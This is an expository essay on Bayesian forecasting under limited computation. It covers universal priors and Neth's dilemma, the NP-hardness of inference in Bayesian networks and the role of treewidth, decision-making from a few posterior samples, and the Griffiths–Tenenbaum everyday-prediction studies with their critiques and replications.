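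If the true source is computable, a universal predictor's forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability one. They can still fail to converge on individual sequences. In *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, Hutter and Muchnik (2006) construct a universal predictor and a sequence on which it fails, even though the sequence passes every computable test of randomness for its source. Such sequences have a total probability of zero, so they matter less than the accuracy of the first few hundred forecasts.

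The machine also determines what counts as simple. Sterkenburg points out that generating programs with biased coin tosses instead of fair ones yields the same class of universal priors, although shorter programs then need not be more probable. The long-run guarantee requires only that every hypothesis have some weight, so it gives no reason to think that a preference for short programs suits the actual world. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) adds that some predictors that are not Solomonoff priors have the same optimality properties.

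### Neth's dilemma

As Sterkenburg reports, the philosopher Sven Neth argued in 2023 that defenders of universal prediction cannot combine their replies to two objections. They answer the objection that the choice of machine is arbitrary by saying that forecasts from different machines converge, and the objection that nobody can compute the forecasts by saying that computable approximations exist. According to Neth, these approximations need not converge.

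Two universal predictors converge because each gives some weight to everything the other gives weight to. A computable approximation cannot give positive probability to every computable sequence. One exception is its diagonal sequence, in which each outcome is one that the approximation gave a probability of at most 1/2. The first n outcomes then have a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ, so the whole infinite sequence has probability zero. Another approximation may give that sequence a positive probability, so the two need not converge.

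For example, on the sequence 010101..., Laplace's rule never gives the next outcome a probability above one half. The repaired version gives the seventh outcome a probability of 0.996 and becomes more certain with each further outcome. Their forecasts never converge, however long both are given the same data. Serious approximations to the universal prior are much less crude than these two predictors, but they have diagonal sequences too.

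Defenders of universal prediction could require all acceptable approximations to rule out the same sequences. That would restore convergence, but only by excluding some computable patterns in advance, which universal prediction was supposed to avoid. Alternatively, an agent could claim that its real prior is the uncomputable one and that the approximation is only a tool for reporting it. It is hard to see what would make this true of a physical machine, since everything the machine does would follow from the approximation.

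The dilemma weakens the claim that the universal prior is objective more than it weakens the case for using approximations. If two approximations both give positive weight to the true source, their predictions will converge to its probabilities and therefore to each other. Broad approximations that share many hypotheses will usually agree after enough data. Subjective Bayesians can accept this, because they never expected agreement to be guaranteed between people with different assumptions.

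### Whether the ideal can guide anyone

Solomonoff suggested in 1997 that the universal prior could serve as a "gold standard" for systems that learn from data, and that researchers can and should get closer to it as their computing power grows. In the 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg objects that this description excludes no computable prediction method. For any such method, even a program that always answers 50–50, someone can design a universal machine and a resource limit so that the machine runs only that method within the limit. The method then counts as an approximation to the universal prior on that machine.

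A defender can avoid this by fixing the machine before looking at any method. The standard can then be used to show that a forecaster falls short. Suppose a forecaster has lost 700 bits on a record, and someone finds a 50-bit program that loses only 500. The universal predictor would have lost at most about 550, so the forecaster is at least about 150 bits short of the standard. But no general procedure can show that a forecaster is close to the standard, because a still better program may remain undiscovered.

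More computing power is also only a partial answer. Solomonoff argued that a long enough search will eventually bring the error as low as possible. For a fixed record, the estimates do converge to the ideal forecast, though more time can make any particular estimate worse. In practice, the record grows during the search. If the agent follows any computable schedule, such as doubling its search time after every outcome, the agent and its schedule together form another computable predictor, which has a diagonal sequence of its own. More computation can extend the agent's performance guarantee to more rival predictors, but never to all of them.

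Fixing the machine also requires a reason to prefer one machine to another. Most people would reject a language with a special instruction for one peculiar sequence as unnatural. That still leaves many ordinary programming languages, and the differences between them can dominate predictions from a short record. The long-run guarantee gives no reason to prefer one of them, because it holds equally for all universal machines. Sterkenburg thinks arguments for a particular machine would look suspiciously like arguments for a particular inductive bias, and that designers would do better to think about which biases suit their problem.

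Solomonoff came to hold a similar view of the machine. For a long time he regarded dependence on it as a serious flaw and looked for an objective choice. When he thought he had found one, he realised he had no use for it, because it left no place for what a forecaster already knows. He compared a doctor who diagnoses strictly by the book with one who also draws on experience with patients. A lawyer might prefer to defend the first doctor's decisions in court, but Solomonoff would rather be treated by the second. A forecaster who uses experience in this way again arrives at a prior that puts most of its weight on local models and a little on every other program.

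## Whether a narrower domain makes Bayesian inference affordable

A prior that puts most of its weight on local models helps an agent with limited computation only if the agent has enough computation to update it. A narrow domain does not guarantee this. Updating even a prior with just two hypotheses can take an infeasible amount of computation if each hypothesis involves many unobserved variables.

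Computer scientists usually study how much computation Bayesian inference takes in Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram with arrows from each variable to the variables that depend directly on it. Each variable has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of values of its parents, the variables with arrows pointing to it. The probability that all the variables take a particular set of values is the product of the matching entries, one from each table. Inference means calculating the probabilities of some variables' values given observations of others.

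### What the hardness results prove

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would give one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists (written P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it.

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. The proof turns a logical formula into a network. Kwisthout's *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* uses the example "neither x₁ nor x₂ is true, and x₃ is not true either". The network has a fair coin toss for each of x₁, x₂ and x₃, and a further variable for each logical connective, whose probability table encodes the connective's truth table. The last of these variables is true exactly when the whole formula is. One of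 the eight combinations of truth values satisfies this formula, so the last variable is true with probability 1/8. For any formula, this probability is above zero exactly when some combination satisfies the formula, and deciding whether one does is a standard NP-hard problem. The network is still easy to write down, because no variable needs more than two parents.

An agent might settle for a rough answer. Always answering 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5, and Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any smaller margin on every network unless P equals NP. To see why, suppose an algorithm always came within 0.49 of the true probability:

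1. Ask it for the probability that x₁ is true, given that the formula is true.
2. If the answer is above one half, set x₁ to true. Otherwise set it to false.
3. Simplify the formula accordingly and repeat with the next letter.

If x₁ is false in every solution, the correct probability is 0 and the algorithm's answer is at most 0.49, so line 2 sets x₁ to false. If x₁ is true in every solution, the answer is at least 0.51. The procedure therefore never discards the last solution, and after 100 questions it has found one if any exists. Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* that algorithms that use random numbers and only have to succeed with high probability face a similar barrier.

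Instead of averaging, forecasters could use only the most probable explanation of the data, as when someone in the coin example uses the 0.8 coin alone. Finding that explanation is NP-hard too, and in 1998 Ashraf Abdelbar and Sandra Hedetniemi proved that even finding one that is nearly as probable is NP-hard.

All these results concern the worst case. If P differs from NP, they rule out a method that is fast on every network, but they don't determine how long any particular network takes. The difficulty also depends on whether the forecaster has observations to account for. Before any observations, a forecaster can estimate a probability to within a fixed margin by simulating the network repeatedly and counting. After an observation, the simplest method is to discard every simulation that doesn't match it, which takes many simulations if the observation was improbable. In the example with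 three coins, about one simulation in 390 would reproduce the exact sequence of ten tosses. For a particular sequence of 100 tosses with 80 heads, about one in 10²² would. Coins have a shortcut because only the number of heads matters, but many models have none.

### The argument that approximation is not enough

Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij argue in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* that approximating Bayesian models of the mind is generally intractable, as exact inference is. Psychologists who use these models have long known that exact inference is too slow for a brain, and many have answered that the brain approximates it. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij accept that brains probably use rough methods, but they object that calling a method approximate does not show that it is fast or that its answers are close to the right ones.

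Researchers who program such methods often find that they work well. Kwisthout and colleagues reconcile this with the theorems by explaining that the programs work well only on some inputs, while the psychological theory covers all of them. A theorist who wants a tractable model should therefore specify which inputs the mind deals with and prove that inference is tractable for those. Even exact inference can be fast if the inputs are restricted in the right way.

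This argument supports domain-specific priors because a narrower domain can make an inference feasible to carry out, whereas Norton wants facts about the domain because they justify the inference. A restriction that makes an inference feasible does not necessarily justify it, or vice versa.

### Treewidth

Suppose a model has 30 yes-or-no variables. A table that lists the probability of every combination needs 2³⁰ entries, or about a billion. If the variables form a tree, in which every variable except the first has exactly one parent, the model needs 118 numbers, two for the first variable and four for each of the other 29.

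A narrower domain also reduces the computation that inference requires. Suppose a forecaster is predicting whether it will rain on each of 30 days, and each day's weather depends only on the day before. It rained on day 1, and the forecaster wants the probability of rain on day 30. Adding up every possible history of the 28 days between would take about 268 million terms. But the forecaster can calculate the probability of rain on day 2, use it to calculate the probability for day 3, and continue to day 30. Each step takes at most four multiplications, for a total of at most 116. This works because, once one day's weather is known, earlier days provide no further information about later ones.

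Treewidth measures how far a network is from this convenient structure. To find it, we arrange the variables in overlapping groups and join the groups into a tree. Each variable must appear in some group together with all its parents, and the groups containing any one variable must form a connected part of the tree. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest group, in the arrangement where that size is smallest. For the chain of days, each group is a pair of neighbouring days, so the treewidth is 1. Kwisthout and van Rooij's *Bridging the gap between theory and practice of approximate Bayesian inference* illustrates low treewidth with two clusters of three variables joined by a single link, and high treewidth with links scattered across all six variables.

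Standard algorithms work through one group of variables at a time, so the computation they need grows exponentially with the treewidth but only linearly with the number of variables. For n yes-or-no variables and a treewidth of w, they process roughly n × 2^(w+1) table entries.

| Variables | Treewidth | Approximate number of entries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 1 | 120 |
| 30 | 20 | 63 million |
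| 300 | 1 | 1,200 |
| 300 | 5 | 19,200 |

The model with 300 variables and a treewidth of 5 needs about one three-thousandth as much computation as the model with 30 variables and a treewidth of 20. A designer who makes a prior smaller without considering its structure may therefore save very little computation.

High treewidth often comes from several causes sharing an effect. A flat battery and an empty tank may be unrelated, but once a driver finds the car won't start, learning that the tank is full makes a flat battery more likely. The calculation therefore has to group all the possible causes of an effect together. With 20 causes, the treewidth is at least 20. The genetic model mentioned earlier had this problem despite its very narrow subject, because every variant in a block could affect the same measurement.

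People who build networks therefore try to give each variable few parents. This helps, but inference can still be intractable even when no variable has more than two parents, as in the networks built from logical formulas.

Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*, prove that any algorithm that has to accept arbitrary networks needs low treewidth to be efficient. Their proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Special kinds of network may still have some other property that a dedicated algorithm can use.

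Noise in a domain can make inference faster. Dagum and Luby showed in 1997 that a randomised algorithm can approximate probabilities quickly if none of the relevant table entries changes too drastically with the values of the parents. If a patient's chance of a headache is between 10% and 30% whatever else is true of them, the highest value is only three times the lowest. In a network built from a formula, the entries jump between 0 and 1. Huggins concludes that inference is hard because of near-certainty. However, Kwisthout notes that the guarantee also requires the number of observed variables to be small, so it is less useful when many separate observations bear on the question.

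### What a simple structure leaves out

A designer can make any model tractable by deleting links until its treewidth is low, but the deleted links may matter. Blokpoel, Kwisthout and van Rooij (2012), in *When Can Predictive Brains be Truly Bayesian?*, give the example of someone who sees a man pick up a scalpel and has to decide whether he is Dr Jekyll, who intends to heal, or Mr Hyde, who intends to kill. A simple model links each identity to one intention. In reality the answer could depend on the place, the patient's health, the weather and the man's mood, all of which may affect one another.

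Blokpoel and colleagues argue that simple models probably suit basic perception but not reasoning about other people, and that a brain with unrestricted models could not do tractable Bayesian inference. They expect the brain's models to lie in between, and say that nobody yet knows what restrictions those models obey. This gap also weakens the general case for domain-specific priors. Proofs show that some restrictions make inference tractable, but we need separate evidence that the domains people and machines deal with satisfy those restrictions.

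Kwisthout and van Rooij give an example that needs both approximation and restriction. In it, a doctor doesn't know a patient's diet or family history. Each combination of these unknown factors has a most probable diagnosis, and the doctor wants the diagnosis that is most probable in the largest number of combinations. Counting them all is intractable, but the doctor can pick combinations at random and take a majority vote. This is fast and usually right if the treewidth is low, each variable has few possible values, and most combinations favour the same diagnosis. The exact count remains intractable even then.

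They offer some support for thinking that human beliefs have low treewidth. In machine learning, limiting a network's treewidth stops it from fitting accidental features of its training data, and human learners also seem to avoid such overfitting. This is only suggestive, because learners can avoid overfitting in other ways. An agent that meets the same type of problem many times can also use amortised inference, doing much of the computation beforehand by training a neural network to approximate the answers.

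### Deciding from a few samples

An agent can also save effort by doing much less inference for each decision. *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) compares an ideal agent, which uses the whole posterior, with one that draws a few random samples from it and chooses the option that most of them support.

Suppose a driver has to choose between a bridge and a tunnel, and the posterior probability that the bridge is faster is 0.7. The ideal agent always takes the bridge and is right 70% of the time. An agent that imagines one state of the traffic, drawn from the posterior, takes the bridge with probability 0.7 and the tunnel with probability 0.3. It is right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. In general, if p is the probability of the likelier answer and q is the probability that most of the samples favour it, the agent is right with probability

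qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

With three samples, q is 0.784 and the agent is right about 61% of the time.

Whether the extra accuracy is worthwhile depends on how long each sample takes. The table shows how many correct decisions an agent makes in 1,000 seconds if each decision takes 10 seconds to carry out and each sample takes either 1 second or 0.1 seconds.

| Samples per decision | Accuracy | Correct decisions, 1-second samples | Correct decisions, 0.1-second samples |
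| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (guessing) | 50% | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 58% | 52.7 | 57.4 |
| 3 | 61% | 47.2 | 59.6 |
| 5 | 63% | 42.3 | 60.5 |
| 7 | 65% | 38.2 | 60.7 |

The agent does best to act after one sample when samples are slow to draw. If they are fast, seven samples are slightly better than five, but most of the gain comes from the first sample.

A probability of 0.7 is close to the worst case for the sampling agent, because near 0.5 even full inference hardly helps, and near 1 a single sample almost always gives the right answer. If all values of p are equally likely, one sample is right 67% of the time on average, against 75% for full inference. Vul and colleagues average over p and find that, when a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, one sample is best whenever acting takes less than ten times as long as sampling. If mistakes carry no penalty, taking a sample is not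 worthwhile until acting takes at least twice as long as sampling. They find a similar pattern for choices among up to 32 options, although the best number of samples reached 75 when sampling took very little time compared with acting.

Their estimate of the actual times involved is, as they say, speculative. A trial in a typical experiment lasts a few seconds and considering a hypothesis might take a few hundred milliseconds, so a trial would last about ten times as long. They also compared 25 earlier experiments in which people repeatedly guessed which of two outcomes would happen. People's choices looked as if they used more samples in the experiments where accuracy earned more (a correlation of 0.61). This fits the theory, though the experiments differed in other ways too.

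The result is about choices, and forecasting is more demanding. A forecaster who draws one sample and treats it as certain has an infinite log loss the first time it is wrong. A more cautious forecaster could apply Laplace's rule to that sample and give the sampled outcome a probability of 2/3. When the true probability is 0.7, this forecaster's average loss is 1.005 bits, slightly worse than always answering 0.5. With three samples the loss is 0.98 bits, and with the full posterior it is 0.88. People may adjust for this. Vul and colleagues report that people seem to use many more samples, or the whole posterior, when asked how likely something is.

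An agent that imagines only a few outcomes can also miss rare disasters. In Russian roulette with one bullet and six chambers, an agent that imagines three outcomes has a 58% chance of never imagining the shot. Vul and colleagues suggest that agents could oversample outcomes with high stakes, which might explain why people overestimate the probability of dramatic events.

The analysis also assumes that each sample comes exactly from the posterior. Common sampling methods approach the posterior gradually, so an exact sample may take many steps. In the worst case, drawing one is as hard as computing the full answer. For example, if a network encodes a logical formula, an exact sample conditioned on the formula being true would be a solution to the formula. Kwisthout and van Rooij accept that a few samples may be enough in some situations, but point out that majority voting remains intractable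 in general. The two positions are compatible. An agent may need only a few samples to choose well when the structure of a domain makes each one easy to draw, but needing only a few doesn't make each one easier to draw.

### Whether approximate Bayesians are rational

Some psychologists take the success of sampling models as a sign that people reason rationally. Levy (2023), in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?*, objects that Bayesian philosophers require beliefs to follow Bayes' rule, and that a mind that only approximates the rule can violate it badly.

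Levy's main example is how people judge whether a tower of bricks will fall. In one successful model, people run a few rough mental simulations, with some uncertainty about where the bricks are. But in a 2020 experiment, people judged it more probable that a tower would fall and the red bricks would land in front of the blue ones than that it would fall at all. The first outcome can't be more probable, since it requires the tower to fall. Defenders of the model later explained the error by supposing that people simulate only part of the scene. Levy replies that even if this is correct, it explains the fallacy without making the judgment rational.

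Levy rejects the defence that people are at least approximately rational. A physicist's simulation, Levy argues, counts as an approximation because the physicist is deliberately saving effort, or because the result is known to be close to the exact answer. Neither is usually true of the mind in these models, since people don't choose to run only a few simulations, and that is far too few to guarantee a close answer.

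Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths have the better reply. They argue that people should be judged by how well they use limited time and computing power, a standard called resource rationality that is closely related to bounded optimality. A driver who samples once and sets off can meet this standard, even though an ideal Bayesian would find the driver's choices inconsistent. Levy answers that resource rationality replaces a question about what to believe with one about how to achieve goals, and that science and other fields still need the stricter standard.

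Levy is right that these are different questions, but the question about goals is more useful for a bounded agent that has to forecast, because an exact posterior is useless if it arrives too late. The objection still matters in practice because the regret bound applies to a predictor that computes its mixture exactly, and it may not hold for an approximation. If the approximation always gives the actual outcome at least 90% of the probability that the exact mixture would, it loses at most about 0.15 bits more per outcome, or about 152 bits over 1,000 outcomes. A forecaster who reports the proportions in a few samples has no limit on this extra loss, because an outcome missing from the samples gets a probability of zero.

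## How well people predict everyday quantities from fitted priors

Someone told only that a film has earned $40 million so far can still guess its final total. The guess depends almost entirely on what they already know about films, so questions like this are a good test of domain-specific priors. In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition* (2006), Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked undergraduates nine such questions and compared their answers with those of an ideal Bayesian who knew the real statistics.

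All nine questions have the same form. Something has reached a value t, and the forecaster has to predict its total, T. For a pharaoh who has ruled for 11 years, t is 11 and T is the length of the whole reign. The prior p(T) describes how common each total is. Griffiths and Tenenbaum also assume that the forecaster is equally likely to come across the film or the reign at any point between its start and its end. A total of T then gives every value of t up to T the same probability density, 1/T, and rules out larger ones. Bayes' rule gives

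p(T | t) ∝ p(T) / T, for T at least as large as t

The prediction is the median of this posterior, the value that the true total is equally likely to exceed or fall short of.

### Three priors and three rules

Film takings roughly follow a power law, in which most films earn modest amounts and a few earn enormous ones. The prior is proportional to T^(−γ), and a larger γ makes blockbusters rarer. The prediction follows in three steps:

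1. Dividing the prior by T makes the posterior proportional to T^(−(γ + 1)).
2. The probability that the total exceeds some value x is then (t/x)^γ.
3. This probability equals one half when x = 2^(1/γ) × t.

The forecaster should therefore multiply the observed value by a constant. For the power law that best fits film takings, γ is about 1.7 and the constant is about 1.5, so a film that has taken $40 million so far should take about $60 million in total, and one that has taken $6 million should take about $9 million.

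The reigns of pharaohs roughly follow an Erlang distribution, which rises from zero to a peak and then tails off exponentially. The density of a reign's total length T is proportional to T × exp(−T/β), where β sets the typical length. Suppose a pharaoh has ruled for t years so far, and the forecaster is equally likely to encounter the reign at any point in it. The likelihood of t is then 1/T, which cancels the factor of T in the prior, so the probability that the reign lasts beyond x years in total is exp(−(x − t)/β). This equals one half when x = t + β ln 2, so the forecaster should add the same number of years however long the pharaoh has already ruled.

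Life spans, if we ignore infant deaths, roughly follow a normal distribution with a mean of 75 years and a standard deviation of 16. The posterior median has no simple formula here, but a computer can find it numerically. The table compares the results with those of the rule for films.

| Age now | Predicted life span, bell-shaped prior | Predicted life span, film rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 | 71 | 27 |
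| 40 | 72 | 60 |
| 50 | 73 | 75 |
| 75 | 85 | 112.5 |
| 96 | 101 | 144 |

With the bell-shaped prior, the predicted lifespan stays near the mean until the man's age approaches it, and then remains a little above his age. The film rule gives a predicted lifespan of 27 years for the 18-year-old and 112 years for a man of 75.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott used the same prior for every duration, proportional to 1/T, which is the power law with γ equal to 1. With this prior, the predicted total is always twice the observed value, so a man of 75 is predicted to live to 150.

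### What the students predicted

One group of 208 undergraduates answered questions about film takings, poem lengths, life spans, pharaohs' reigns and lengths of marriages. Another group of 142 answered questions about film running times, terms in the US House of Representatives, baking times for cakes, time on hold on the telephone, and again lengths of marriages. Each student saw one of five values of t for each quantity, and the instructions asked for intuitions rather than complicated calculations. Griffiths and Tenenbaum took the real distributions from public records, including records of 5,302 films, 1,000 poems and 126 pharaohs. They compared the students' median answer at each value of t with the optimal prediction.

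People's median predictions for life spans, film running times, film takings, poem lengths and terms in the US House of Representatives were indistinguishable from the optimal predictions. Their answers about cake baking times were also close to optimal, although those times have an irregular distribution that fits no standard formula. The model had no adjustable parameters for fitting these answers. The results did not fit Gott's rule or the older claim that people ignore priors when they make judgements. The researchers dropped the marriage questions because 52% of the students said that marriages last forever.

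Griffiths and Tenenbaum could not test the accuracy of people's predictions about time on hold, because researchers disagree about the true distribution. They instead looked for the prior that best explained the answers, and found a power law with γ = 2.43. Under this prior, the predicted total wait is 1.33 times the time already spent waiting, so a caller who has waited three minutes should expect to wait four in all.

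The students' predictions for the pharaohs had the right form but were too high. A separate group of 35 students, when asked for the typical length of a reign, gave a median answer of 30 years. An Erlang distribution with that median has a β of 17.9, whereas one fitted to the historical reigns has a β of about 9.34 and a median of about 16 years. The rule adds 12.4 years to the reign so far with the students' β and 6.5 years with the historical β. For a pharaoh who has ruled for 11 years, it therefore predicts a total reign of about 23 years with the students' β and 17.5 years with the historical one.

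The cost of this mistake is easy to calculate if real reigns follow the Erlang distribution and questions come at random points within them.

| Forecaster | Prediction after 11 years | Average error over all reigns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses the true prior | 17.5 years | 6.5 years |
| Uses the students' prior | 23.4 years | 8.0 years |
| Always doubles | 22 years | 9.3 years |

Doubling the years ruled so far happens to do better than the students' prior for a pharaoh who has ruled for 11 years, but it predicts a total reign of only 2 years for one in his first year and 46 for one who has ruled for 23. Overall, a prior with the right shape and nearly twice the right scale beats a rule that uses no knowledge of the domain. Griffiths and Tenenbaum suggest that the students reasoned by analogy with modern monarchs and adjusted too little for the shorter lives of ancient Egyptians.

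### How much each person knows

In 1906 Francis Galton collected visitors' guesses of the weight of an ox at a livestock show. Their average was 1,197 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198, though few of the visitors can have been that accurate. In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, which has the same title as the study it criticises, Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008) argue that the students' medians may also be accurate because they combine many people's answers. Each student answered only one question about each quantity, so the data don't show what any individual knew about its distribution.

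Mozer and colleagues simulated people who each remember only two examples of a quantity. Each simulated person discards any example smaller than the observed value and predicts the smallest that remains. If none remains, the person guesses 30% above the observed value. Someone who remembers poems of 12 and 40 lines would predict a total of 12 lines for a poem that has reached line 5, 40 for one at line 20, and 65 for one at line 50.

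For six of the eight quantities, the medians of these simulated crowds were closer to the students' medians than the Bayesian model's predictions were. Mozer and colleagues measured each model's error relative to how much the students' medians varied, so always predicting the average of those medians would score 1. The Bayesian model scored between 0.08 and 0.38 on seven quantities but 1.06 on film running times. Even small errors raise the score a lot for running times because the students' answers hardly varied, but "indistinguishable" is still too strong a word for that fit.

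The simulated crowd did much worse on life spans. Few simulated people remember anyone who lived beyond 96, and the rest guess 30% above the observed value, which gives 124.8 years. Reducing the guess to 3% above the observed value fixed this. But that change relies on knowing that a man of 96 has little time left while a film may have a long run ahead, which is the kind of domain knowledge the simulated people were supposed to lack. In the journal version of *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Mozer and colleagues add that the variability of the students' answers is more consistent with each student relying on two memories than with near-perfect knowledge.

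A direct test needs many answers from each person. Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009), in *The Wisdom of Individuals*, asked 35 people 20 questions about each of eight quantities, in mixed order. They used iterated learning, in which each answer sets the range for the next question about the same quantity. If someone predicted that a film would take $80 million in total, the computer picked a random amount between $0 and $80 million and later asked about a film that had taken that much so far.

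The two theories predict very different results. If someone's answers already follow their prior and they answer each question with a random draw from the posterior, their next answer also follows the prior. This follows from Bayes' rule because the computer chooses the next t exactly as the model's likelihood assumes. Under mild conditions, the answers come to follow the prior from any starting point, so the researchers can infer the prior from them. A person who relies on two fixed memories ends up repeating one answer. If the memories are of films that took $30 million and $80 million, then once the person answers $30 million, every later question gives a smaller amount and they answer $30 million each time.

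People generally kept adjusting their predictions to the observed value. Over the last ten questions about film takings, 34 of the 35 people tended to predict more when the observed value was higher, as did 32 for both poems and pharaohs. Only 19 did so for running times, but a bell-shaped prior also predicts nearly constant answers there. The distributions of people's answers generally resembled the real ones, with some errors in spread (for pharaohs and film takings) and in shape (for running times and cakes). The two-memory model fitted the distributions slightly better for poems and life spans, and the Bayesian model fitted better for the other four quantities compared.

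This is good evidence that individuals know more than two examples, but it doesn't show that they use more than a few at a time. As Lewandowsky and colleagues point out, someone with many memories could pass the test by retrieving a new handful for each question, much like the people who decide from a few samples in the work of Vul and colleagues. The experiment also can't separate a person's prior from how they turn it into an answer, since only the answers are visible.

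That second step matters a lot for an individual forecaster. Someone who has the true prior for pharaohs but answers with one random draw from the posterior is off by 9.3 years on average, compared with 6.5 for someone who reports the median. For this quantity, the random draw is no better than always doubling. The median answer from a crowd of such people can be optimal even though each of them forecasts much worse than the ideal Bayesian.

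### How much depends on the analyst's assumptions

The optimal answer depends on more than the prior. Marcus and Davis, in *Still searching for principles*, object that Bayesian psychologists have no general principle for choosing the other parts of a model. For example, Griffiths and Tenenbaum use the median of the posterior, while other studies use its most probable value or a random draw from it. In the table, the prior for films remains a power law with γ at about 1.7, and one other assumption changes at a time.

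| Assumption | Prediction for a film that has taken $40 million |
| --- | --- |
| As in the study | $60 million |
| Answer with the mean of the posterior | $96 million |
| Answer with the most probable total | $40 million |
| Treat $40 million only as a minimum | $106 million |
| Takings halve each week, and the question comes at the end of a random week in a ten-week run | $41 million |

Films earn most of their money early, so a film that is still showing has probably taken most of its total already. If people hear about films while they are still showing, the students who predicted $60 million in the last row overestimated. Similarly, the model assumes that a friend's favourite line is equally likely to come from anywhere in a poem, but people tend to choose first or last lines.

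The two critics also point out that plots of the total make the fit look better than it is, because the total includes the part already observed. Anyone who knows that a poem has a fifth line knows that it has at least five lines, whatever their prior. For a pharaoh who has reigned 11 years, the students' prior overestimates the total reign by 34% but the remaining reign by 92%.

Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, had already answered similar objections from other critics. They say that "optimal" has no meaning until someone specifies the problem, and agree that claiming optimality requires strong constraints on the assumptions. They argue that the 2006 study met this requirement by taking its priors from collected data. Goodman, Frank and colleagues (2015), in *Relevant and Robust*, replied directly to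 Marcus and Davis that "an optimal analysis is not the optimal analysis". Marcus and Davis think this sidesteps the problem.

The data constrain the priors, but not the choice of the median or the assumption about when people come across a film. But the study used the same two assumptions for every quantity, and they produced curves of three different shapes that the students' answers followed. An analyst who could choose a new assumption for each quantity could have got a good fit much more easily. The fit therefore supports the claim that people adjust their predictions to the type of quantity. It gives weaker support to the claim that their predictions are the best possible, because that claim also requires the assumptions to be true of films and poems.

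Marcus and Davis also accuse the field of selecting tasks on which people do well. People are good at judging whether a tower of blocks will fall, but many adults misjudge which way a balance beam will tip because they count the weights and ignore their distance from the pivot. People who extrapolate sensibly from a film's takings can also let an arbitrary number influence an estimate. The nine questions weren't a random sample of the predictions people make, so we can't infer from the study how often everyday forecasts are this good.

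The questions also leave out some of the hardest parts of forecasting. They concern quantities whose past distribution is still a good guide, so they don't test how well people predict when conditions change. They also reveal little about how people judge rare events, because the median hardly depends on them. Suppose two forecasters both predict $60 million for the film that has taken $40 million. The first uses the power-law prior and gives the film a 2% chance of passing $400 million. The second uses an Erlang prior with the same median prediction and gives it about 4 chances in a million. Their predictions would have scored the same in the study, but if the film does pass $400 million, the log loss on that event is 5.7 bits for the first forecaster and 18 for the second.

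### Replications and local buses

The original measurements have replicated well. *Descriptive vs. optimal bayesian modeling* (2015) compares the original answers with new data from Tauber, Navarro, Perfors and Steyvers and with a student's unpublished replication, and finds that both the numbers and the shapes of the curves agree closely. Tauber and colleagues nevertheless drop the claim that people's predictions are optimal. They fit more flexible Bayesian models to the answers, with parameters for how people weight evidence, and use them to describe what people believe instead of what they ought to believe.

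Familiarity with a domain does not guarantee a good prior. In the Psychonomic Society's *You may know more about Egyptian Pharaohs than about your local bus*, Lewandowsky describes experiments by Rachel Stephens and colleagues, who used iterated learning with people in Australia and China. The Australians predicted baking times well but greatly overestimated the number of stops on Beijing bus routes. As expected, the Chinese participants predicted bus stops better than baking times, but they underestimated the number of stops even though they knew the bus system. In two further experiments, Australians also underestimated public transport in their own city.

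Both groups did well on the pharaohs, about whom they presumably knew much less. This differs from the overestimates in the 2006 study, so the error in the students' prior may not be typical. Stephens and colleagues suggest that people predict well when they can retrieve suitable numbers from memory. People have seen figures for human life spans and the reigns of modern monarchs, and can adapt these to Egypt. But bus passengers seldom count the stops, so they have to choose a plausible range and then pick a number within it, which leaves more room for bias. If this explanation is right, a person can ride the same bus for years without acquiring a usable prior for the length of its route.

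## What happens when the prior is wrong or the forecast reaches far ahead

The students who predicted pharaohs' reigns had a prior with the right shape but nearly twice the right scale, and their forecasts were still useful. A prior can also have the wrong shape or leave out the truth. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, hold that every model now used in the social sciences is false, and that a moderate amount of data is often enough to reject any of them. A defender of domain-specific priors therefore has to explain how a forecaster can do well under misspecification, the case where no hypothesis in the prior is true.

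### The closest hypothesis

Suppose the coin lands heads with probability 0.7, but the forecaster's prior contains only the three coins from the box.

| Heads probability | Average loss per toss, in bits |
| --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 1.72 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 |
| 0.7 (the truth, missing from the prior) | 0.88 |

A hypothesis's posterior weight is proportional to its prior weight times 2^(−total loss), so the coin with the lowest average loss ends up with nearly all the weight. After 100 tosses with 70 heads, the 0.8 coin has about 225 times the weight of the fair coin. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) gives the general result for a finite list of hypotheses. The posterior concentrates on the hypothesis closest to the truth if the outcomes come independently from one fixed source, every hypothesis has some prior weight, and a single hypothesis is closest. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional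 Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves a similar theorem for infinite sets.

"Closest" here means having the lowest expected log loss. If the true probability of heads were 0.65, halfway between 0.5 and 0.8, the fair coin would be closer, with an expected loss of 1.00 bits against 1.02, because the 0.8 coin has such a large loss on tails.

The forecaster who settles on 0.8 when the true probability is 0.7 loses only 0.04 bits per toss more than someone who knows the truth. So a false prior predicts well if one of its hypotheses has nearly as low an expected loss as the truth. *Posterior Convergence of Nonparametric Binary and Poisson Regression Under Possible Misspecifications* (2020) reports a bound by Shalizi that depends only on this excess loss. In the coin example, the bound guarantees that the forecast ends up within about 0.34 of the true probability, while the actual gap is 0.1.

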